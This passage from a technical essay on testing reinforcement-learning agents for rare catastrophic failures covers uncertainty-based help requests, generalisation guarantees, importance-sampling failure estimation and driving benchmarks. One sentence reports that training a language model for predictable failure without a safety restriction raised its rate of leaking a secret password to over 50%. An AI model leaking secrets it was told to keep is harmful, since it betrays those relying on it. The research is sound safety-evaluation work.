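OATML also suspects that ensembles can make behavior incoherent over time. For example, some agents in the ensemble might favor a running jump over a pit while others favor stopping at the edge. If the balance between them shifts from one step to the next, the character may slow down and then jump without enough speed. Changing plans halfway does little harm on the grid because there is no momentum.

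The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the two tasks differed not only in timing but also in their learning algorithm, number of networks and image complexity. A cleaner experiment would add ice to the lava grid, so that an agent that steps on the ice slides into the lava over the next few steps. The agent makes no choices while it slides, so an ensemble would have no plan to disrupt. If ensembles stopped helping there, the delay would be the likely cause.

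Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to consider ensembles. They train one agent, then train several new networks to copy its policy and average the copies. This process, called *distillation*, needs only a fraction of the experience needed to train several agents from scratch. Their theory covers tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. If the copies learn from shoulder positions 90 degrees apart, using a larger ensemble or copying the policy on a more varied set of states improves the guaranteed performance at the angles in between.

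An ensemble of copies trained on varied data performed significantly better in unseen environments than the original agent, even in experiments that did not meet the theory's strict assumptions. Because the copies have the same teacher, they may also disagree less about timing than agents that learned separately, but they could all learn a dangerous habit from it. Weltevrede and colleagues also measured returns rather than catastrophes, so their result reopens the question that CoinRun raised but does not settle it.

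### Using disagreement to call for help

The five CoinRun agents were more useful for predicting catastrophes than for preventing them. Each agent had a network that estimated the value of the current state. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean $\mu$ of the five estimates with their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$U = a\mu + b\sigma.$$

The experimenter chooses the weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold at which $U$ triggers a call to a human. The mean reflects the agents' predictions of how well the episode will go, and the spread measures how much those predictions differ. A large spread can be a sign of unfamiliar surroundings.

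The researchers ran one episode on each of 1,000 unseen levels and checked how well $U$ predicted a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten steps. They plotted ROC curves, which show the share of catastrophes caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. With 10 training levels and a one-step warning, including the spread clearly improved the predictions. It helped less with 200 training levels or a ten-step window. Catastrophes were also harder to predict over ten steps in general.

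The signal was therefore strongest when there was too little time to act on it. A jump lasts five steps, so a person warned one step ahead can do nothing because the agent is already in the air. The ten-step window leaves time to act, but the spread added less at that range. When danger is rare, there are also more false alarms for each correct one, as with blockers, and ROC curves do not show this. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, a signal that catches 90% of dangerous moments with a false-alarm rate of 5% gives about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

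In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) went further and let a CoinRun agent act on the advice it received. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and continue to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in varied places, stood in for the human expert.

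The researchers tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall, after it had passed the coin. An anomaly detector that examined the agent's internal representation of the screen did better. Asking at random moments did significantly better than the five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector.

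To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two other programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One was given the screen and asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other was given only the first agent's internal representation and asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. The representation apparently did not include the coin, since the agent had never needed to detect it. If so, no measure of uncertainty based on that representation could reveal that the coin had moved.

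Their agent was missing a reward rather than avoiding lava, so the results don't show that the 2019 signal would fail, but they do show that a good prediction score isn't enough to establish that a help signal is useful. A researcher who proposes such a signal should let the agent use it and compare the outcome with that of an agent that makes the same number of requests at random times.

### Guarantees for unseen layouts

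An agent may also do well on held-out layouts by luck. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with a probabilistic guarantee against this. The guarantee covers MDPs the agent has never trained on, provided they come from the same distribution as the training MDPs, and it works with various definitions of safety.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2021 analysis assumes exact knowledge of how well the policy performs in each sampled MDP. With that knowledge, the basic calculation is short. Suppose a policy performs acceptably on all of $n$ independently drawn layouts. If it were unacceptable on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all layouts, the chance of drawing none of those would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting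 this equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of a wrong guarantee, gives

$$\varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one episode is enough to know the outcome exactly. The two-route grid needs more episodes, because one safe crossing provides almost no evidence about a 1-in-1,000 risk of collapse.

Schnitzer and colleagues drop the assumption:

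1. Run the fixed policy for $m$ episodes on each of $n$ new layouts.
2. For each layout, calculate a lower bound on the policy's average performance that is correct with probability at least $1-\beta$.
3. Count the layouts, $k$, whose lower bound is below the required performance.
4. Choose how many of the other bounds, $K$, must be correct, and solve for $\varepsilon$.

If $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials with probability $p$, the equation is

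$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)\le n-K] = \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,1-\beta)\ge K]-\left(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\right).$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, the policy then meets the requirement on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all layouts. A program can try every $K$ and keep the smallest $\varepsilon$.

One of their tests resembles the two-route example. An agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, and the longer route is usually more reliable. The chance of slipping varies between layouts. The researchers used 200 layouts with 1,000 episodes each, set $\delta$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.0001, and compared the guarantees with results from ten million episodes. The guarantees were correct, fairly close to the measured values, and higher for the longer route. This was also true of simulated robots, so the method does not depend on the environment being small.

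Uncertainty about each layout considerably weakens a guarantee. The table shows the results of the two calculations at 99% confidence if the policy passes on every layout.

| | Performance known exactly | Performance estimated from episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of layouts guaranteed after testing 200 | 97.7% | 92.8% |
| Layouts needed to guarantee 99.9% | About 4,600 | Over 14,000 |

Rare catastrophes also increase the number of episodes needed on each layout. If 1,000 episodes on a layout all end without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is still 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 9,200 episodes without a catastrophe. Doing this on 200 layouts would take about 1.8 million episodes, and the rate could still be above 1 in 1,000 on up to 7% of unseen layouts.

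The choice of performance measure matters as much. On the two-route grid, the short route would meet a required average return of 40, but the detour would not. A researcher who cares about collapses should therefore certify the probability of finishing without one rather than the average return.

Where one failure is unacceptable, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a different guarantee, which covers the next episode on a new layout. It requires independent samples, so only one episode from each layout counts, as in the lava-grid test. Showing with 99% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 new layouts without a catastrophe. In a simulator that generates layouts automatically, this takes much less computation than running thousands of episodes on each layout.

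### Dangers the generator never produces

Held-out layouts arrange the same elements as the training layouts in new ways. In ordinary held-out CoinRun levels, the coin is still at the far right, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs right would pass. Testing on those levels would not have exposed the fault that Trinh and colleagues studied.

A held-out set can also miss dangers that the generator does produce. If one layout in 10,000 has an especially deadly arrangement, a test on 1,000 layouts has a 90% chance of missing it.

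Recent studies distinguish kinds of novelty more carefully. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests simulated running robots on target speeds withheld from training, but treats this as the easier case because the new speeds come from the same range as the training speeds. In its harder tests, the agent trains with obstacles and goals placed towards the centre and then faces a different arrangement. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two generators, RandDistShift and SwordShieldMonster, that build on lava world and produce grids to a researcher's specifications. The researcher can use such tools to repeat the lava-grid test and control how much the test maps differ from the training maps.

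Another approach lets the agent keep learning in the new environment, but carefully. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) first trains a model in varied simulated environments, where failures are harmless. The model learns to predict catastrophic states and estimate its own uncertainty. In the new environment, the agent plans to avoid any action that might lead to a catastrophe. In tests that included driving and handling objects, it had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptive agents. The agent can be cautious about unfamiliar physics, but it learns what counts as a catastrophe from the training environments.

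None of these methods prepares an agent to avoid a hazard unlike any it has encountered. If the training maps contain only lava, a blocker has no examples of deep water, and a guarantee based on those maps does not apply to maps with water. Schnitzer and colleagues leave shifts between the tested and actual distributions to future work. An experimenter can withhold a type of hazard, for example by training with lava and fire and testing with water. This test is much harder than one that only rearranges the lava, but it still covers only a hazard the experimenter thought of.

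## Measure a failure rate too small to see

An agent that avoids catastrophe in every test episode may still have a failure rate above zero. How high that rate could be depends mainly on the number of episodes.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

The earlier calculation for layouts that all pass also works for single episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ takes this many independent episodes without a failure:

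$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The car company imagined by Uesato and colleagues, which can tolerate at most one crash per 100 million miles, needs 300 million miles without a crash. They suggest at least 100 million, but a car right at the limit has a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash. Their appendix also wrongly puts the chance of seeing no failure in $2/p$ episodes, where $p$ is the failure rate, above 50%, although the formula beside it gives 14%. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites billions of miles for testing on real roads.

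Each failure during the test raises the number of episodes required.

| Failures seen | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans 3,000 episodes, sees a collapse and then extends the test to 4,700 has given the agent two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%. If the researchers retrain the agent after a failure, the episode count starts again from zero.

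Safe agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

Estimating the failure rate takes far more episodes than bounding it. The walking robot of He and colleagues failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so estimating its failure rate with an error of about 10% would take 100 failures, or some 280,000 simulated runs.

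In a toy environment, the designer can sometimes avoid this by counting exposures to the danger instead of disasters. On the two-route grid, a collapse happens only if the agent takes the short route and the bridge is rotten, and the designer knows that the bridge is rotten with probability 0.001. If an agent takes the short route in 40 of 400 episodes, its collapse rate is about $0.1 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 15%. Counting collapses would take over 400,000 episodes to reach the same precision. This method works only if the designer knows how likely each exposure is to end in disaster.

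### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Without that knowledge, a tester can still save effort by choosing which episodes to run. Uesato and colleagues assume that the tester controls an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a track, but not the chance events that follow. They train a network to predict $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from starting conditions $x$. Running this network takes much less computation than simulating an episode.

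The finished agent fails too rarely to supply training examples for the predictor, but it failed much more often earlier in training, and the training log contains those episodes. The predictor learns from each episode's starting conditions and outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was using. Uesato and colleagues left out episodes from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very frequently.

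They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a car drives alone on a randomly generated track in TORCS, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophe. In the second, a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom starts in a random standing pose and must not fall. To make failures rarer than usual, they trained the car on sharper turns, which cut its failure rate roughly twentyfold, and trained the humanoid with demonstrations from another agent, which cut its failure rate roughly fourfold.

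To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Varying the draws is safer when the predictor is imperfect, because its highest prediction may be a mistake. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly testing the single worst starting condition would be quicker.

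The table gives medians for five agents per task. "Replay" means rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures in training, most recent first.

| Search for one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Replay | Found none | 10,000 episodes |
| Predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Time with random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
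| Time with predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

By the $3/p$ rule, random testing of the median humanoid would need 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training. Replay is easy to set up and often helps, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle every pose it had previously failed on. For the cars, fewer than twenty of the logged tracks could occur in the test, because training had used sharper turns than the test allows.

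### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search concentrates on the hardest cases, so the share of its episodes that end in failure is a poor estimate of the true failure rate. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions $x$ from an altered distribution $Q$ instead of the true distribution $P$. They count each failure as its importance weight, $P(x)/Q(x)$, and each success as 0, then take the average. As with oversampled collapses, the sampling probabilities cancel in the average, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the predictor is, as long as $Q$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

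The choice of $Q$ affects only the variance, which depends on the average squared result, $\sum_x P(x)^2 f(x)/Q(x)$. This is smallest when

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

If one track is 100 times as likely as another to cause a crash, the tester should therefore oversample it by a factor of 10, not 100. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, with a 1-in-10 chance of a crash, and the rest are easy, with a 1-in-100,000 chance.

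| Sampling rule | Tests on hard tracks | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 1% | 99,000 |
| In proportion to $f$ | 99% | 99,000 |
| In proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ | 50% | 3,800 |

Sampling in proportion to the failure probability $f$, rather than its square root, is no better than random testing here. The tester rarely visits an easy track, and a crash on one has about 10,000 times the weight of a crash on a hard track, so one such crash can dominate the result. The square root applies because the outcome depends partly on chance during the episode. If the starting conditions fully determined it, $f$ would always be 0 or 1 and the two rules would be the same.

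The tester draws starting conditions at random and accepts each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Computing the weights also requires the average acceptance probability, which the tester can estimate from many draws without running the agent.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. They obtained the true rates by running 5 million random episodes in driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed from 11,000 to 750 in driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than in the search, and the accuracy target is loose, since the highest acceptable estimate is nine times the lowest.

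Even a rough estimate can help choose between agents. The researchers saved fifty versions of a humanoid at regular points in training and tried to identify the safest. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the fifty had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The predictor-based method picked a version more than three times as safe as the one random testing would pick on average. The choice mattered because safety did not improve steadily during training, and the final version was not especially safe.

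The researchers call the threefold figure conservative because they assigned a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, instead of zero, to two versions that never fell. Each of the fifty versions was tested separately for 160,000 episodes. But 160,000 episodes without a fall only show that the rate is below about 1 in 53,000, so the assigned rate could be too low or too high.

### Whether weaker agents fail in the same way

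The predictor is useful only if early versions of an agent fail in situations similar to those in which the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case in which the failure probability is a product, $f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how hard the starting conditions $x$ are and $h$ describes how weak the agent $\theta$ is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn $g$ about 100 times as fast from the early version's log. An error in $h$ does no harm, because it multiplies every prediction by the same number, which changes neither the ranking nor $Q$.

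Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption by rerunning 4,547 logged starting conditions from a parking task with the final agent. In the rerun, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The final agent had therefore overcome about 60% of the old failures, and about three in ten of its own failures were new. Random exploration during training may explain some of the changes. The log was still a useful guide, but a predictor's accuracy on logged outcomes alone partly reflects how well it predicts earlier versions of the agent.

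A failure the predictor misses can badly distort the estimated rate. Suppose an agent always fails on two kinds of track, each of which makes up 1 in 2,000 tracks. The predictor recognises the first kind but gives the second a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the same as a safe track. In a test of 750 episodes, there is a 78% chance that the second kind never appears. If it doesn't appear, the tester sees about 250 failures, all of the first kind, and gets a precise-looking estimate of half the true rate. If it appears once, the estimate jumps to about two and a half times the true rate. Over many tests the estimates average to the true rate, but most single tests give an estimate that is too low.

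Uesato and colleagues describe several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, so it is less likely to rate a dangerous case as safe. Their humanoid predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log. When none is close, its output moves towards 50%, which directs tests to unfamiliar poses. The tester can also replace the square root with a smaller power, which makes sampling more even.

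They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. However, when the random tests find nothing, the tester has to rely on the predictor, and any kind of failure the predictor misses would go unnoticed. The $n$ random episodes still give an upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate that does not depend on the predictor, so both numbers are worth publishing.

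Another protection is to mix the true distribution into $Q$, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when testing language models. If a tenth of the tests come from the true distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and a kind of failure that the predictor misses completely still appears at least a tenth as often as in random testing. Work by He and colleagues uses a similar mixture to keep every scenario possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify the failure probability of a whole set of starting states.

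### Searching for the worst layout

Some methods only look for failures, without estimating a rate. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and match human performance on average. They repeatedly altered the mazes to make the agents do worse, and found some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that random sampling almost never produces such mazes, and that they remained difficult for the agent even with many walls removed.

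Mazes in which one agent failed also tended to make other agents fail, including agents with very different network designs. This is some independent evidence that a predictor can learn from one agent's failures to predict another's, although these agents were not earlier versions of each other.

The maze search doesn't measure how often such failures would occur in use. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) also point out in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* that it can produce mazes that the training generator never would. A failure on such a maze reveals a weakness, but it doesn't count toward the failure rate on the original distribution. The search also has to run the agent on every candidate maze, which takes too long in slower simulators.

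Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, tests only valid configurations and uses a predictor trained on the agent's log. It changes the features of a configuration that most affect the predicted risk, rather than picking the riskiest of many random draws. In parking, humanoid and driving tasks, it found 50% more failures than the 2018 sampling method, and the failures were more varied. *DreamTest* learns to predict whole episodes step by step. With the same number of real simulator runs, it found 22% to 79% more new failures (those not already in the log) than the best earlier combination of methods.

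### An adversary that acts at every step

Choosing the starting conditions is not enough when the danger arises later, such as when another car brakes halfway through an episode. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced *accelerated policy evaluation* (APE) for such cases. It builds on the ASA algorithm, which Frank and colleagues also adapted. In APE, an adversary controls the environment's random events at every step, while the agent's policy stays fixed.

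APE learns $v(s)$, the probability of a catastrophe from state $s$, and changes the probability of each event according to how much it raises that risk:

$$\text{new probability} = \text{true probability} \times \frac{v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the event. Suppose the risk is 0.001 now and would be 0.05 if the car ahead swerved, which it does 1% of the time. The adversary makes it swerve $0.01 \times 0.05/0.001 = 50\%$ of the time, and importance weights correct the estimate. If $v$ were exact, every simulated episode would end in catastrophe and every one would give the same weighted result, so the estimate would have no variance. APE has to learn $v$ as it goes, and it keeps the probabilities above a small floor to limit the weights.

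On a small grid with moving lava, a trained agent failed to reach its goal in about 4 of 1,000 episodes. APE's estimate of the failure rate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing. Both estimates were close to the true rate.

A harder test used a left turn at an intersection, where the agent crashed into another car in 1.7 of every million episodes. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that a version of APE with function approximation converged within about 1,000 episodes, while random testing would need 1,762,193. The second number is $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash in one episode. Running that many episodes gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, but a precise estimate of $p$ would take many more.

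However, APE's estimate was not precise either. Over five random seeds, it averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9. That is the right order of magnitude, which is impressive after 1,000 episodes, but a single run could easily be several times too high or far too low. In a lunar-landing task with a failure rate of 1.3 in 1,000, random testing's estimates varied less than APE's.

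The intersection results also show that an ordinary error measure can give a better score to a useless method. A rival based on the cross-entropy method estimated a crash rate of essentially zero for every seed. Its estimates had no variance, and their overall error was 1.7 in a million, compared with 3.1 for APE. Random testing, which produced no crashes, also scored 1.7. A better way to compare estimators of tiny probabilities is to check how often each one falls within a stated factor of the truth, as Uesato and colleagues did, because an estimate of zero always fails this test.

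The rival method produced many crashes during sampling, but Xu, Huang and colleagues suspect that they covered only some of the ways to crash. A failure predictor can have the same problem if it recognizes one kind of dangerous track and misses another. APE also requires a simulator in which the experimenter can set the other car's behavior and knows the true probability of each behavior.

### Forecasting the worst case from milder scores

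Importance sampling and APE have to cause failures in order to estimate how often they occur. A *forecast* instead extrapolates from episodes in which nothing terrible happened, using extreme value theory. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The tester gives each layout a risk score that measures how close the agent comes to failure, and fits a straight line to the highest scores. If $S(\tau)$ is the share of layouts with a score above $\tau$, the line is

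$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b.$$

For example, if one layout in 100 scores above 10 and one in 1,000 scores above 14, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 4 points. The forecast for the worst layout in a million is then $14 + 3 \times 4 = 26$.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the sources of error in the forecast. Chance variation in the highest few scores usually makes the forecast too high, and a bend in the tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set happens to contain no layouts of a rare, risky kind. The line then describes only the ordinary layouts, and the forecast is too low. A better way of fitting the line cannot fix this if the scores on ordinary layouts carry no information about the scores on rare ones.

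They therefore change the agent instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of layouts into a small group to make the forecast and a large group to check it, then adjust the agent's network to reduce the forecast's error. An agent could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they use only adjustments that would lower a layout's risk score. They also tried training without this restriction on a language model that had to keep a password secret. The forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

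In the gridworld, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding visible traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts have traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 includes about three layouts with traps on average. A layout's risk score is the agent's regret, the gap between its expected return and the best possible return on that layout. The table shows how much each approach reduced the squared error of the forecast. Calibration here means correcting the forecasts using past errors on the training layouts.

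| Approach | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1× | 6× |
| More training for average return | 15× | 26× |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14× | 52× |

The new training also raised the average return by 27% and cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18% and a factor of 2.6 for ordinary training. Without calibration, though, ordinary training improved the forecast just as much, so the new method's forecasting advantage on this grid depends on calibration. When the researchers estimated each score from sampled episodes instead of calculating it exactly, the new training did better even without calibration, as long as each layout had at least eight episodes.

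The method still requires knowing about the danger. Its training sets were as large as the intended deployment and included the rare layouts with traps. It is most useful for making many forecasts from small test sets drawn from a familiar range of layouts. It also needs a score that rises as the agent gets closer to disaster. The rotten bridge provides no such score because every safe crossing looks the same.

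### What a study should report

A reader can judge a claim about a rare failure only if the study includes the following details.

- **Episodes run.** The study should give the number of test episodes and distinct layouts, and state whether the researchers fixed these numbers in advance.
- **Failures seen.** This is the raw count before any weighting, with timeouts listed separately. An estimate based on three failures deserves less trust than the same estimate based on 300.
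- **An interval.** Two collapses in 3,000 episodes give a 95% interval from 0.08 to 2.4 per 1,000. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a negative lower limit here, and with no collapses it gives an interval of zero width. In that case the study should report the $3/n$ limit.
- **Results for each seed.** Thirty failures in 30,000 episodes could come from ten trained agents that each fail about once in 1,000 episodes, or from one that fails once in 100 and nine that never failed. The five humanoids in the 2018 study differed threefold, from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000.
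- **The tail level.** A CVaR figure needs its $\alpha$ and the number of episodes in the tail. The worst 0.1% of 3,000 episodes is only three episodes.
- **Any change to the test distribution.** If the researchers oversampled a danger, the study should give the true and altered probabilities, explain where the true ones came from, and state the largest importance weight. If they searched for failures without weighting them, they should present the results as examples and not as a rate.

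## Judge whether results carry over to driving

An agent trained on the two-route grid cannot drive a car. It chooses among four moves, while driving requires continuous steering and braking, and identifying what is ahead from sensor data. Three other results of a grid study might carry over to driving, and each would need different evidence. The training method that led the agent to take the detour might also lead a driving agent to keep its distance from other cars. If that method outperformed four others on the grid, it might do so again in traffic. The procedure used to measure the collapse rate might also work for measuring a crash rate.

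| What may carry over | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Trained policy | The same network performs well in the new setting without retraining |
| Training method | Agents trained with it in the new setting do better than agents trained without it |
| Ranking of methods | Several methods finish in the same order in both settings |
| Way of testing | Its estimate matches a failure rate measured independently in the new setting |

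The driving studies described below use larger simulators or recorded traffic, and none tests whether a gridworld result holds for a vehicle on the road.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous situations on real roads are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them. Driving also involves so many variables, such as weather, road layout and other people's behavior, that the few dangerous moments differ greatly. The problem gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In object recognition, common cases can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one.

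Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, which a network estimates by averaging a contribution from each training sample. Suppose a fraction $p$ of samples are safety-critical and the ordinary ones contribute zero on average. Replacing every ordinary contribution with exactly zero leaves the average unchanged but removes noise. If contributions are typically as large in ordinary samples as in critical ones, then

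$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all samples}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical samples only}).$$

With $p = 0.001$, the ordinary samples make the variance at least 1,000 times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as $-\log_{10} p$, but the variance ratio only doubles each time $p$ halves.

The condition on ordinary samples does not hold for every learner. On the two-route grid, the agent learns from safe crossings that the short route saves eight steps. If it ignored them, it would learn only from collapses and would avoid the bridge however small the risk. A car trained only on crashes would have a similar problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that the critical data must also include near misses, in which the car did something right.

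### A testing method that reached a real car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoided this difficulty by training the traffic instead of the car. The policy of the car under test stays fixed, and a network learns when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous. The network can learn almost nothing from uneventful moments, so training can skip them.

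1. Use recorded driving to estimate how often drivers make each maneuver.
2. At each moment in a simulated episode, estimate whether the car could crash within about a second.
3. Delete the moments without danger and join the remaining ones together, so that the result of the episode reaches them directly.
4. Train the network on these moments to choose the probability of each dangerous maneuver.
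5. In the test, multiply each crash by its importance weight.

The other vehicles behave normally except at selected moments, so most steps have a weight of 1. This helps prevent the runaway products of weights that occurred on the windy cliff.

The network's reward is zero for an episode without a crash. For a crash, it is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the traffic distribution $q$ that the network is learning and one for the fixed distribution that supplies its training episodes. If $P(x)$ is the true probability of episode $x$, the average reward works out as

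$$-\sum_{x\,\text{with a crash}} \frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}.$$

Maximizing this reward minimizes the variance of the estimated crash rate. Uesato and colleagues had the same aim when they chose starting conditions for their tests. When the network collected episodes from the traffic it was learning to create, instead of from the fixed distribution, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and was trained to cause crashes. It learned to do so with Feng and colleagues' method, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but made no progress when the same algorithm was trained on all the data. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

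| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

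The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on two closed tracks while a simulator supplied the surrounding traffic, so it could "crash" into simulated vehicles.

The evidence for accuracy is strongest on the simulated two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million episodes in ordinary traffic, which included about 37 crashes at the measured rate, and both approaches gave the same crash rate within their margins of error. Nobody could do the 25 million runs needed to repeat that check on a track. With only 117 runs, a rare kind of crash may never appear, and the calculated margin of error would not show that it was missing. The tests also varied only the road and the moving vehicles. Because those vehicles were virtual, the tests could not show whether the car's sensors would detect real ones.

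The best evidence of transfer to driving is for a testing method that alters the probabilities of events and corrects the results with importance weights. The correction works for the same mathematical reason on a ten-state MDP and on a test track. On the track, though, the probabilities treated as true come from a traffic model, which may be wrong.

### Trained policies on slightly different roads

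A policy can fail after a small change even within the simulator it was trained in. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this in CARLA, a widely used 3D driving simulator. The benchmark has 100 matched pairs of short routes, which average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic conditions. One contains a standard CARLA situation, while the other makes a targeted change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. A difference in scores between the two routes therefore reflects that change.

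The changed routes cover 17 new scenario types, and developers are not allowed to train on them. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the matched routes. PlanT 2.0, the most successful model on the standard routes, dropped from 85% to 58%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so impossible tasks account for few of the failures.

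The next table covers the four models that did best on the standard routes. The score combines the success rate with a measure of driving quality.

| Kind of change | Example | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs a new behavior | Both lanes are blocked, so it must stop and wait | 53.6% |
| The car must steer round something unfamiliar | Construction site without its usual sign | 33.6% |
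| The car must slow down for something unfamiliar | Animal crossing the road | 7.2% |
| The car should ignore the change | Traffic cone in the next lane | Smallest of the four |

Several models had learned the usual cues for an obstacle instead of checking whether the road was clear. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard construction sites but zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. Another model, TransFuser++, failed completely when they removed the sign. These failures resemble those of a gridworld agent that has memorised where the lava is. A gridworld study can easily use the same paired design by testing each agent on a map and on a copy with one change.

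Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they do not claim that their scores predict performance there. Leike and colleagues similarly treated their gridworlds as minimal checks.

### Training on manufactured danger

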